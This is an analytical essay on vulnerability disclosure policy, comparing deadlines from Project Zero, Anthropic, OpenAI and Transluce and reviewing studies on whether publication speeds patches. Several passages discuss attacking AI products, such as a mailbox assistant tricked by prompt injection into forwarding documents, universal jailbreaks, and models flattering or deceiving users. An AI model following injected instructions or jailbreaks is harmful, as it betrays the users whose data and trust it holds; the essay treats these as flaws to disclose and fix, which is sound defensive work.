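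Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. It does not explain how these differ from the details it shares when the patch comes out. In June 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, complained that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy seemed to contradict itself, and quoted the clause about sharing details after a patch. The new version keeps that clause.

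Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect the disclosure deadline. Project Zero ignores severity on the grounds that it does not affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but the expected damage from another day of silence is the chance of discovery multiplied by the harm, which does depend on severity. However, publishing an unfixed flaw also does more damage if it is severe, and a single deadline avoids arguments over ratings. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a critical flaw moderate.

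OpenAI has been more reluctant to name a date. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for flaws in other people's software that left timelines open-ended by default. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five-stage plan that OpenAI proposed in October 2026, after two months of work on the PHP flaws. The plan is for critical flaws that reach many products at once:

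1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company, for example, might test a temporary defence.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

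Maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. The group would reconsider its timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers started using it, a public patch revealed it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk. OpenAI is still asking maintainers, researchers and operators how long the whole process should take.

Project Zero would object to stages two and four. By default it declines to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks, slow down patches and choose companies inconsistently. OpenAI's plan makes more sense for something like PHP, where a single patch does not reach everyone, but the risk of a leak grows with each stage.

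### Which rules apply to AI products

Anthropic's 30 days and OpenAI's five stages apply to flaws the companies find in other people's software. Neither sets a deadline for a researcher who finds a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also covers only third-party software.

Separate rules cover the companies' own products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers the security of its systems and directs reports of jailbreaks to a different address. Anthropic says in its HackerOne bounty terms that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. Anthropic will give an outside maintainer 30 days to fix a serious flaw, while people who report flaws through its own bounty have to wait for its permission to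 disclose them. A fixed limit would be fairer to those researchers, though there may be good reasons to treat a hosted service differently. OpenAI's rules for giving CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations.

Google's Project Zero examines any widely used software, so it could report a flaw in an AI product. The 2026 reports listed on its *Reporting Transparency* page cover image decoders, graphics drivers, operating systems and similar software, but no chatbots or AI models.

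Independent researchers can also write their own rules. Crnkovic's personal disclosure policy gives a vendor 45 days, with publication 14 days after a patch. Crnkovic will consider an extension for technical reasons but not to suit a vendor's commercial interests.

Transluce, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* dated 27 August 2026. It is the first published policy here to address AI products from the outside researcher's point of view. The table compares its terms with those of the other policies.

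| Policy | Flaws covered | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Flaws the team finds in widely used software | 90 days, then 60, then 30 |
| Anthropic, for other people's software | Flaws Claude finds | 30 or 45 days from 2027; 90 until then |
| OpenAI, for other people's software | Flaws OpenAI finds | Open-ended by default |
| OpenAI's five-stage plan | Critical flaws affecting many products | Not yet decided |
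| Anthropic, for its own products | Flaws reported through its bounty | Until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Transluce | Flaws in AI systems it evaluates | Generally up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behaviour |

### Transluce's policy, clause by clause

Transluce wrote its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI systems. According to Transluce, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover under requirement 5.4. By that description, another evaluator could set a different deadline or use different definitions and still comply.

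Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and pass three tests. People must widely agree that it is undesirable. It must give malicious users meaningful help in doing concrete, near-term harm. And it must have a specific technical fix that the developer could feasibly make. Conventional security bugs generally qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and failures involving biological weapons or hacking.

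The mailbox assistant that forwards documents on a stranger's instructions would probably pass all three tests. Nobody wants it to do that, and a thief could exploit the flaw immediately. No complete fix exists for prompt injection, but the developer could make the assistant ask its owner before sending anything, which is a specific and feasible remedy. If the only remedy were to train a model that never confuses instructions with data, the flaw would fail the third test.

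Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example, but they fit the definition less well because developers often have no specific fix beyond blocking the wording in the report. Transluce presumably includes them because the harm could be severe, but it would be clearer to consider separately how harmful a flaw is and whether anyone can fix it.

For security vulnerabilities, Transluce will generally tell the developer first. If the product is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If Transluce reasonably believes that the flaw may affect other AI systems, it may also tell their developers and the companies that host them. This partly addresses the problem of attacks that work on several models, but the policy doesn't require it, so other developers can't count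 on being told.

Behavioural flaws include most of what Transluce studies, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and bad responses to users in a mental health crisis. Transluce does not promise developers advance notice of these flaws. It decides case by case, considering whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

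The last consideration can reverse the usual order of disclosure. Suppose a chatbot encourages users' delusions. An attacker gains little from learning this, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager gains a lot, so two months of silence would mostly protect the developer's sales. Transluce is right not to apply a security embargo automatically to a flaw of this kind. A developer could fairly reply that if evaluators decide case by case, it can't predict when it will be told about a flaw. Even without an embargo, the evaluator could send the developer a draft a few days before publication, which would delay the warning very little and let the developer point out mistakes.

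Transluce also reserves the right to give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This means its staff don't have to warn a company that might sue, and it gives developers another reason to offer legal protection. But the company's users did not choose its legal terms, and they are at risk if attackers learn of a flaw before the developer does. Reporting the flaw through a coordinator such as CERT/CC might protect both the evaluator and the users.

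Confidentiality agreements can also override the policy. Developers sometimes give evaluators special access under such agreements, and Transluce says it will then follow the spirit of its policy as far as it can. The policy may therefore be weakest in the cases where evaluators learn the most about a system.

### Is 30 days too short?

The argument for shorter deadlines is that flaws no longer stay secret for long. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic said its old policy assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw. It now believes that models can help write fixes and that if one model finds a flaw, another probably will too. If so, a long embargo leaves users exposed while they believe they are safe.

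Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports the most flaws to, and they feared that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more severe ones. Some vendors might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change.

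Project Zero's records suggest that, if vendors keep their present pace, in 2028 the team will publish most of its findings before vendors fix them. By 3 November 2026, the team had made 84 reports that year that were at least 30 days old, and vendors had fixed 18 of them (21%) within 30 days. Of the 74 reports that were at least 60 days old, vendors had fixed 32 (43%) within 60 days. Six reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. These vendors knew they had 90 days, so they may have been able to work faster.

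Volunteers who maintain open-source projects may find it harder still. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12%. Some of those reports must have been recent, but the gap is very large. ITPro reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears maintainers will burn out and give up.

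Anthropic has not always kept to its own deadline either. In June 2026, VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had still not published ten findings that were past the 90-day mark. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on high- and critical-severity flaws that were already past the limit. This was probably better for users than publishing them all at once, but it gives maintainers some reason to doubt that the new 30-day deadline is firm.

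Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) that the pace of AI cannot override the need for a process driven by humans and trust. Its *Beyond automation* gives some practical reasons. Customers had opened 1,132 support cases about Copy Fail by 12 May 2026, and more than 1,300 by later that month. Some depended on old applications that tend to break when they install updates, so a patch may not be safe for them to install as soon as it is available. Others wanted to know what a severity score meant for them, which depends on how they use the software. Red Hat sells this kind of help, so it has an interest in the argument, but the customers' questions were real.

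The two sides are closer than they appear. Anthropic has a person review its findings before it reports them, and it tries to agree with each project on a pace the maintainers can sustain. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* programme, security engineers check flaws found by AI and help write the patches. In both cases, people still do the work that Red Hat values, but under more time pressure.

How long a researcher should wait before publishing a flaw in an AI product depends on the repair. Thirty days is reasonable for a missing access check in a chat service, because customers don't have to install anything. No deadline will produce a complete fix for prompt injection, so a researcher could instead set a deadline for a first safeguard, such as having the system ask the owner before sending mail. She could also agree with the developer in advance how often the attack may still succeed when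 she retests it. Patch records can help show whether deadlines make companies fix flaws faster.

### How much detail to publish

Project Zero normally publishes full technical details, often with code that demonstrates the flaw. It argues that such code is rarely a ready-made attack. The code usually covers one of several steps, and anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could probably have found another way in. Defenders can use the details to decide which patches are urgent and to check that a fix works.

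That defence is weaker than it was, since Project Zero itself now says that AI has made attacks much easier to build. It hardly applies to many AI flaws. A working jailbreak is text that anyone can copy and paste, so a researcher who publishes one before the developer has responded gives readers the whole attack.

Sometimes the developer declines to fix the flaw. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, the team publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. This makes sense if the vendor thinks the flaw is harmless, because the vendor has little reason to ask for silence. AI developers may also decline because they don't know how to fix the problem. In that case the researcher should still warn people about the risk, but she has good reason to leave out the text that triggers the flaw.

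For models that anyone can download, a longer embargo does not make the details of an attack safer to publish, because the attack will still work on existing copies when the embargo ends. Transluce says it may withhold information about such models, and about other systems that nobody can feasibly patch, when releasing it would do more harm than good. Researchers can still publish the affected versions, the kind of weakness, the attack's success rate and the steps operators can take, such as limiting what the model may access. They can share the working attack text privately with people who are building defences.

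In other cases, the model's output is the dangerous part. If a researcher gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the instructions remain dangerous even after the developer blocks her method. Transluce may withhold such details, as well as child sexual abuse material. The researcher can report how many test questions the model answered and how a qualified specialist assessed the answers, without publishing any of them. Transluce may also redact personal information, which matters when a model reveals someone's private data.

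Transluce has a further reason to withhold some examples, even from the developer: they can be used to test the repair. Suppose a researcher has 100 texts that make a model misbehave, and each works about 40% of the time. She sends the developer 70 and keeps 30. After the repair, the 70 never work, but the 30 still work 40% of the time. The developer has blocked particular wordings without fixing the weakness, and she could not have discovered this if she had sent all 100.

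Merely announcing that a flaw exists can help an attacker find it. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." Project Zero considers it harmless to say that it has reported a flaw in a named product, because all complex software has flaws. That is reasonable for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but an attacker who read that a particular mailbox assistant is open to prompt injection would immediately know what to try.

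When a researcher withholds details, readers cannot check her claim and the developer can more easily dismiss it. She can reduce this problem by publishing her method, the number of trials and the results, and by letting an independent expert examine the rest in confidence.

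## Does publication make developers fix flaws sooner?

A deadline can protect users only if developers respond to it. The usual argument is that a developer saves money by delaying a repair while its customers bear most of the cost, and that publication shifts some of that cost back to the developer. Researchers have tested parts of this argument on conventional software, mostly with data from the early 2000s.

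### Why a developer might wait

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang set out the argument as a model in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). A developer picks the patch date that keeps its own total cost as low as possible. In simplified notation, that cost is:

C(t) + s × L(t, d)

Here t is the number of days from the report to the patch, and d is the number from the report to publication. C(t) is the cost of having a patch ready by day t. It falls as t grows because the engineers don't have to drop other work. L(t, d) is the amount customers lose to attackers before the patch arrives. The developer bears a share s of those losses through cancelled contracts, support calls and damage to its reputation.

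The developer delays patching as long as waiting another day reduces its patching costs by more than it increases the developer's share of customers' losses. Publication lets more attackers use the flaw, so customers lose more each day and the developer has a reason to patch sooner. If the developer's share, s, were zero, publication would give it no such reason, however much its customers lost.

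In an invented example, a patch ready by day t costs $3.6 million divided by t, so a 60-day patch costs $60,000 and a 30-day patch costs $120,000. Customers lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public. The developer bears a tenth of these losses.

| When the researcher publishes | When the developer patches | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 60 | $600,000 |
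| At once | Day 30 | $1,200,000 |
| On day 30, announced in advance | Day 30 | $300,000 |
| On day 20, announced in advance | Day 30 | $600,000 |

Immediate publication halves the wait for a patch but doubles customers' losses, because 30 days of public exposure do more damage than 60 days of secrecy. Announcing a 30-day deadline produces a patch just as early, with a quarter of the losses from immediate publication. Shortening the deadline to 20 days doesn't help, because the developer still finds it cheapest to patch on day 30, leaving customers exposed to a public flaw for ten days. A faster patch therefore doesn't by itself show that publication was good for users.

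Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) work out the general case in *Optimal Policy for Vulnerability Disclosure*. They conclude that a developer usually patches later than would be best for society because it bears only part of the losses, and that a body such as CERT/CC can correct this by shortening the secrecy period. Sometimes the developer then releases its patch on the day of disclosure, as in the third row of the table. They also find that a longer secrecy period does not always lead to a better patch. In practice, a researcher choosing a deadline rarely knows any of the amounts in the formula.

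There is some evidence that developers bear a share of the losses. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that software companies lost about 0.6% of their market value on average when newspapers and industry sources reported flaws in their products. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be $300 million, far more than most patches cost.

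The fall in share price was larger for small companies, for companies in competitive markets and for severe flaws. It was also larger when the company had no patch at the time of disclosure, so companies have a financial reason to finish a patch before publication. However, flaws that reach the newspapers are not typical, and a fall over a few days does not prove that the company will lose that much business.

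### Evidence from patch records

Arora and his three co-authors tested the model on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information company that hosted Bugtraq. One vulnerability often affects products from several vendors, and each vendor must release its own patch, so the team tracked each vendor separately, for a total of 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs.

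In one study, disclosure raised the estimated hazard rate, the chance that a vendor that has not yet released a patch will do so at a given moment, by nearly two and a half times. Instant disclosure brought patches forward by an estimated 35 days or so. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the work, reported similar figures. Vendors were 137% more likely to patch because of disclosure, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

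A higher hazard rate means a shorter average wait for a patch. In a hypothetical case, a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw is secret, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, publishing immediately cuts the average wait to 40 days. If the researcher publishes on day 45 instead, the average wait is about 62 days, and there is a 64% chance that the vendor has not released a patch by the time of publication. A real vendor's daily chance changes as its engineers make progress.

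The example also assumes that the vendor does nothing differently until publication, but a vendor that expects a flaw to become public on day 45 may hurry from the start. CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule in October 2000, so many vendors in the study were probably already under some pressure while their flaws were still secret. If so, the comparison between disclosed and undisclosed flaws understates the effect of a credible threat of publication.

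Other differences between the two groups could bias the result in either direction. A researcher may publish a flaw early because it looks easy to fix, in which case the vendor would have patched it quickly anyway. Or she may publish because the vendor has ignored her for months, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Publication can also speed up a patch for reasons other than pressure, if outsiders give the vendor's engineers a better diagnosis or a suggested repair.

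Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Comparisons of disclosed and undisclosed flaws need to account for these differences, but severity scores and product types cannot capture everything that leads a researcher to publish. Ruling out the remaining differences would have required assigning publication dates at random.

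Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis. CERT/CC may also have taken on the flaws that vendors would have considered urgent anyway. But the finding suggests that a developer's response may depend partly on who tells them about the flaw. Experiments that vary the sender of a report can test this more directly.

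The age of the data is a more serious problem for anyone using these numbers today. From 2000 to 2003, many companies had no regular process for receiving flaw reports, and few paid outsiders to find bugs. A company that already has security staff working through a queue of reports may have less room to speed up. But attackers can now use published details much faster, which should give developers a stronger reason to hurry. The finding that publication speeds up fixes is probably more reliable than the estimate of how much.

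### A plot that points the other way

In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016), Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering data, re-plotted data that Arora and colleagues had made available. The data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, covered 2001 to 2003, and appear to be a second data set that Arora's team used to check its main result.

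Jones plotted the share of flaws that remained unpatched over time (a survival curve) and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than flaws only the vendor knew about. One would expect the opposite if publicity pressured vendors to fix flaws sooner.

He suspected that researchers were more likely to report severe flaws privately and that vendors fixed severe flaws first. If so, vendors would patch privately reported flaws faster even if secrecy did nothing to help. He therefore fitted a Cox model, a standard method that here estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate at which flaws are patched. After allowing for severity, year, open-source status and vendor size, he concluded that patches for privately disclosed flaws took on average 35% longer. The difference was about 90% for flaws with low severity scores and 13% for those with high scores.

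Jones's printed results do not support his interpretation, which seems to restore the popular belief. In a Cox model of this kind, a positive coefficient means the patch arrives sooner. Jones says he coded private disclosure as 1 and public disclosure as 0. With that coding, and at the average severity he gives, his coefficients imply that privately disclosed flaws were about 2.8 times as likely as publicly disclosed ones to be patched at any given moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002 and 0.7 times as likely in 2003.

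Jones may have read the coefficients backwards, in which case private reports led to faster patches in two of the three years, or he may have described the coding backwards, in which case his results broadly match those of Arora and colleagues. He calls part of the calculation "hand waving" and the quality of the model very poor. The model accounted for little of the variation in patch times, with an R-squared of 0.148, where 1 is a perfect fit. A later version had an R-squared of 0.231 and gave a figure of 63% instead of 35%.

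His analysis is therefore weak evidence for either side. The survival curve is still a useful warning against comparing average patch times for public and private reports, because researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish.

### Do deadlines work before they expire?

Most researchers who set deadlines hope never to publish an unfixed flaw, so the important question for them is whether the threat of publication speeds up patches. McQueen, Wright and Wellman examined this in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (2011), after several research organisations had introduced deadlines. Wright returned to it in his master's thesis, *Software Vulnerabilities* (2014).

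Wright compared how long flaws bought by the Zero Day Initiative remained unpatched before and after it announced a deadline. He used a rank-sum test, which ranks the waiting times from both groups together and checks whether one group's times tend to be shorter. He concluded that shorter deadlines seem to make vendors patch faster, "within limits". He found no evidence that deadlines of less than six months are effective, though this doesn't show that they are ineffective. Researchers had little experience with shorter deadlines at the time, and Google launched Project Zero two months after the thesis appeared.

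Project Zero's records cover more than a decade of 90-day deadlines. The table combines the team's published totals with counts from its public logs.

| Flaws counted | Number | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by February 2015 | 154 | 85% |
| Under the rules in force from February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 85% |
| Reported from June to December 2025 | 38 | 63% |
| Reported in 2026 and at least 90 days old by 3 November | 46 | 80% |

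Google Project Zero usually quotes a higher success rate, 96.9% for 2015 to 2025, which includes fixes that arrived during the 14-day grace period. The lower figure for 2025 comes from its *Reporting Transparency 2025* log. More than half of the late fixes in that log were for Windows flaws that Microsoft patched after 92 to 103 days. Three other flaws took about 200 days to fix. With so few reports, a handful of slow fixes can change the percentage considerably.

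In 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 95% of 73 recent flaws within 90 days, and cited this as a sign that deadlines were working. But the figure covered only flaws that researchers had reported since 1 October 2014 and vendors had fixed by mid-February. A flaw reported in December could be counted only if its vendor had fixed it within 90 days, so the figure left out many of the slow repairs.

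Even an accurate success rate does not show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline, because there is no comparison group. Project Zero offers a before-and-after comparison. For over a decade, its researchers had let vendors decide when to disclose, and many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under deadlines, one vendor's response to flaws in the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and another vendor released security updates twice as often. The team does not name either vendor, and companies were also improving their security practices for other reasons during those years.

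The timing of the fixes is better evidence. Of the 1,927 flaws reported under the 2015 to 2025 rules, vendors had not fixed 298 by day 90. They fixed 238 of those in the next 14 days. If each unfixed flaw had been as likely to be fixed on a given day as it was, on average, in the first 90 days, they would have fixed only about 75. This comparison is crude, because repairs do not arrive at a steady rate, and Project Zero grants the extra 14 days only when a vendor says that a patch is coming. Still, so many fixes just before the last possible date suggest that vendors plan around the deadline. Some may hold back an easy fix because they have time.

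Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, reported that the average fix time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. He warned that the samples were small and that the averages could shift if the team examined different products. About half of the fall between 2019 and 2021 came from a miscellaneous group of smaller vendors and projects, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. If that average had stayed at 63, the overall average for 2021 would have been about 60. The 90-day deadline was in force throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the fall.

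Schoen also suggested that vendors might treat Project Zero's reports differently from other people's because the team will publish if the vendor misses the deadline, and because it has a reputation for accurate reports. An unknown researcher who sets the same deadline gets only the first advantage, and only if the developer believes she will publish. Project Zero's figures don't show how much each advantage contributes.

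A fast response to one report may also slow down others. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have delayed work on reports without a deadline to fix the flaws it reported. Suppose two flaws are equally serious, and engineers move the fix for the one with a deadline from day 80 to day 40 and the other from day 40 to day 80. The researcher who set the deadline sees a much faster fix, but users as a whole are no safer. The team hopes that vendors will set better priorities once more researchers use deadlines, though giving every report a deadline could simply add stress.

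### What carries over to AI products

None of these studies covers an AI product. The incentive model applies most directly to ordinary bugs in AI services, such as a missing access check, because publication lets more attackers use the flaw, customers may leave, and the developer can fix it completely. The model also fits the mailbox assistant's flaw fairly well, although the repair will probably be partial.

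The argument that publication speeds up fixes by increasing customers' losses applies less well to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak seldom harms the user and publishing it may not increase those losses. A published jailbreak can still embarrass the developer or worry large customers, which gives the developer some reason to act. The developer might respond by blocking the published wording, because that is the quickest way to stop people from posting new examples.

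Where embarrassment is a weak incentive, the law may provide another. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (2012) that vendors patch faster when they face legislative pressure. Vendors were also quicker to fix flaws that exposed or altered data than flaws that made a system unavailable. AI companies may behave similarly, since unauthorised access to data is among the types of flaw they most readily accept reports about.

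When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, users have no update to install, which changes how much time publicity can save. For conventional software, Schoen measured the delay before installation for 75 flaws in open-source web browsers. On average, developers took 8.8 days to make a patch public and another 37.3 days to include it in a release. Pressure to release more often could therefore have shortened the wait much more than pressure to write patches faster. A company that runs its own AI service can avoid most of the release delay and all of the installation delay, but its staff still need time to understand the flaw, agree that it matters, and build and test a safeguard.

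Partial repairs make the patch date hard to define. Suppose an injection attack works 40% of the time when a researcher reports it. On day 10 the developer adds a filter that cuts the rate to 15%, and on day 60 it releases a new model that cuts the rate to 5%. The repair took 10 days if the first change counts, or 60 days if the rate must fall to 5% or less. If the attack must stop working entirely, the flaw has not been fixed. Publicity could bring the filter forward from day 10 to day 3 without making the new model arrive any sooner.

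A useful study of AI products would track each attack's success rate over time. A research group with a few dozen similar flaws to report could randomly give half of them a 30-day deadline and the other half a 90-day deadline. It would run each attack the same number of times every day, along with variations it had kept from the developer, and compare how quickly the success rates fell. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises when researchers choose which flaws to publish. The developer might still move staff from one group of reports to the other, so the researchers would need to include several developers and watch for delays in the 90-day group.

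### Publishing is different from publishing harshly

The patch records contain dates, severity scores and vendor names, but not the tone of the public write-ups. A dry notice and a blog post that calls the company's engineers incompetent would both count as disclosure if they appeared on the same day with the same details. The faster patches that Arora and colleagues found are therefore no evidence that insulting developers makes them fix flaws sooner.

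Under the incentive model, harsh wording could either speed up a fix or delay it. If an angry post attracts more press coverage, the developer may lose more customers and have a stronger reason to hurry. But the post may make engineers less willing to ask the researcher for help, and a repair takes longer if they have to rediscover what she already knows. If the post seems unfair, readers may take the developer's side, which would reduce the pressure.

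Vendors responded faster to flaws handled by CERT/CC, which writes plain technical notices, than to other flaws. This weakly suggests that harshness is unnecessary, though CERT/CC's reputation and contacts could explain all of that difference. For researchers who want a flaw fixed, the evidence supports setting a credible disclosure date and keeping to it, and they can do both politely.

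## Do the sender and the framing of a report change whether it is acted on?

An experiment can show whether the wording of a report mattered, which patch records can't. A team finds thousands of websites with the same problem, randomly assigns each owner a message, and later checks which sites have been fixed. Some owners get no message and serve as a control group, since some sites get fixed anyway.

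Since 2014, several teams have run experiments that varied who sent the message, how it arrived, and its framing, meaning the kind of problem the sender described.

### Eighteen versions of one message

In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) looked for German websites with a privacy problem in their use of Google Analytics, a service that tells owners how people use their site. The owners had not turned on a setting that makes Google shorten each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) before storing it. The team found this problem on 12.7% of about 1.3 million sites. A German court had recently ruled that an owner who left the setting off had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The team chose this problem because software can detect it reliably from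 outside and owners have no technical reason to leave it unfixed.

The experiment covered 4,754 websites run by 4,594 owners. The team wrote 18 versions of the message, one for every combination of two media (email and letter), three senders and three framings. The senders were a private citizen, a computer science group at one university and a law group at another. In the mildest framing, the sender warned that the missing setting harmed visitors' privacy. In the second, the sender said it broke the GDPR, and in the third, the sender added that fines can reach 4% of annual turnover.

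The team sent the messages at the start of July 2019. About a month later, it sent a reminder to owners who had not yet acted, and a month after that it revealed the experiment. The table shows the share of owners who had fixed the problem at each stage.

| Group | Fixed before the reminder | Fixed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 33.7% | 49.1% |
| Letter | 44.4% | 60.3% |
| Private citizen | 40.1% | 56.1% |
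| Computer science group | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Law group | 45.0% | 59.7% |
| Privacy | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| GDPR | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| GDPR and fines | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| All notified owners | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| Control group | 7.0% | 9.2% |

The best and worst versions were much further apart. When the law group sent letters that mentioned fines, 76.3% of owners fixed the problem, compared with 33.9% when the computer scientists sent emails about privacy.

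Those two groups differ in medium, sender and framing, so the 42-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of them. The groups in between help separate the three effects. The computer scientists reached 60.7% when they mentioned fines in their emails. The law group reached 64.6% with the same kind of email and 76.3% by letter. Each factor's share of the gap depends on the order in which the changes are made, but framing accounts for at least 20 of the 42 points in any order.

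Framing also had the most consistent effect of the three factors. Mentioning fines raised the final repair rate by 15 to 27 percentage points compared with the privacy framing, regardless of who sent the message or how it arrived.

The sender's effect is less clear. Only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant, and it varied with the framing. Before the reminders, the law group did better than the computer scientists with the privacy framing and when it mentioned fines. When both cited the GDPR without mentioning fines, they did about equally well. The individual groups were small, with roughly 150 owners for emails and 290 for letters, so chance could explain this pattern.

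The team also mistakenly mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group, even when the first letter had not. This may have slightly raised some of the final figures in the table, but it did not affect the 76.3% or the 33.9%.

Because of the mistake, the study also tested what happens when a researcher starts gently and then increases the pressure. Among owners who had ignored the law group's first letter, 45% fixed the problem after the reminder if both letters mentioned fines, compared with about 30% if only the reminder did. No comparison group got a second mild letter, so the increased pressure may still have helped. The team suspects some recipients recognised the letterhead and didn't read the second letter closely.

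Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the fixed sites had the problem again. Of the notified owners who fixed it, 36% had removed Google Analytics instead of changing the setting. Removal was about as common in every group, so the legal warnings were probably not the reason. Almost a fifth of the owners who later answered a survey had not known that their site used the service.

### Trust and action

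Maass and colleagues analysed survey answers from 477 owners. Of those who rated the message, about 69% agreed that it had seemed trustworthy. The team also asked what had made the owners trust or distrust it.

| Reason for trust (377 owners) | Share | Reason for distrust (252 owners) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It came from a university | 46% | It looked like a threat, spam or an advertisement | 25% |
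| They could check the sender or the facts | 32% | Layout | 18% |
| Correct facts and a detailed explanation | 25% | Wording | 16% |
| No request for money and no threat | 20% | The sender's motive was unclear | 15% |

Some features had opposite effects on different people. Twenty-five owners trusted the message more because it was a physical letter, while 12 trusted it less for the same reason. One of the 12 asked why anyone would bother to send a letter. The survey probably overestimates trust, because people who thought the message was a scam had little reason to answer more questions from the same sender.

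Trust did not predict very well whether owners fixed the problem. They rated the private citizen as the least trustworthy sender, but they fixed the problem about as often for him as for the computer scientists. They trusted letters and emails about equally, but letters led to more repairs, perhaps partly because spam filters blocked some of the emails.

Maass and colleagues suggest that owners may have feared a private citizen's message was the first step towards legal action, though the team collected no data on this. The fear would have had some basis, because German law lets a company's competitors send it a formal warning and charge it for the cost. If this explanation is right, some owners acted out of worry, and a high repair rate doesn't show that they thought well of the sender.

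Open hostility was rare. Of the 764 recipients who contacted the team, 260 sent thanks and 204 asked for help with the repair. Nineteen complained, including some who threatened legal action or tried to bill the researchers for their time.

### Many reports never reach a reader

Maass and colleagues had people look up every address by hand, and only 3.5% of their emails bounced. Teams that rely on automatic methods have had much more trouble. In 2016 Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, described an attempt to report flaws at 35,832 websites. They divided their full set of more than 44,000 vulnerable sites into five equal groups, one of which was the control. They tried a different route for each of the others:

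- Standard addresses, such as "webmaster" at the site's own domain.
- The contact listed in WHOIS, the public register of domain owners.
- The company hosting the site.
- Coordinators such as national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which they asked to pass the report on.

Recipients opened only 5.8% of the reports, and about 40% of those led to a repair. That amounts to about 2.3% of the notified sites, plus any that owners fixed after reading only the first email. After a month, 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable. Better wording in the reports could not have influenced owners who never opened them.

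WHOIS contacts worked best, with a 13.8% increase in repairs over the control group, and standard addresses worked worst, with 7.7%. These are the corrected figures from USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2016).

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, also got the best results by writing directly to WHOIS contacts. They notified thousands of organisations about exposed industrial control systems, apparent gaps in firewalls, and computers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. They compared direct contact with messages sent through national CERTs or the US government's CERT, short messages with detailed ones, and English with the recipient's own language, and also tested a link to an information page. Putting the details in the message itself worked best, but most recipients still did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only part of the problem.

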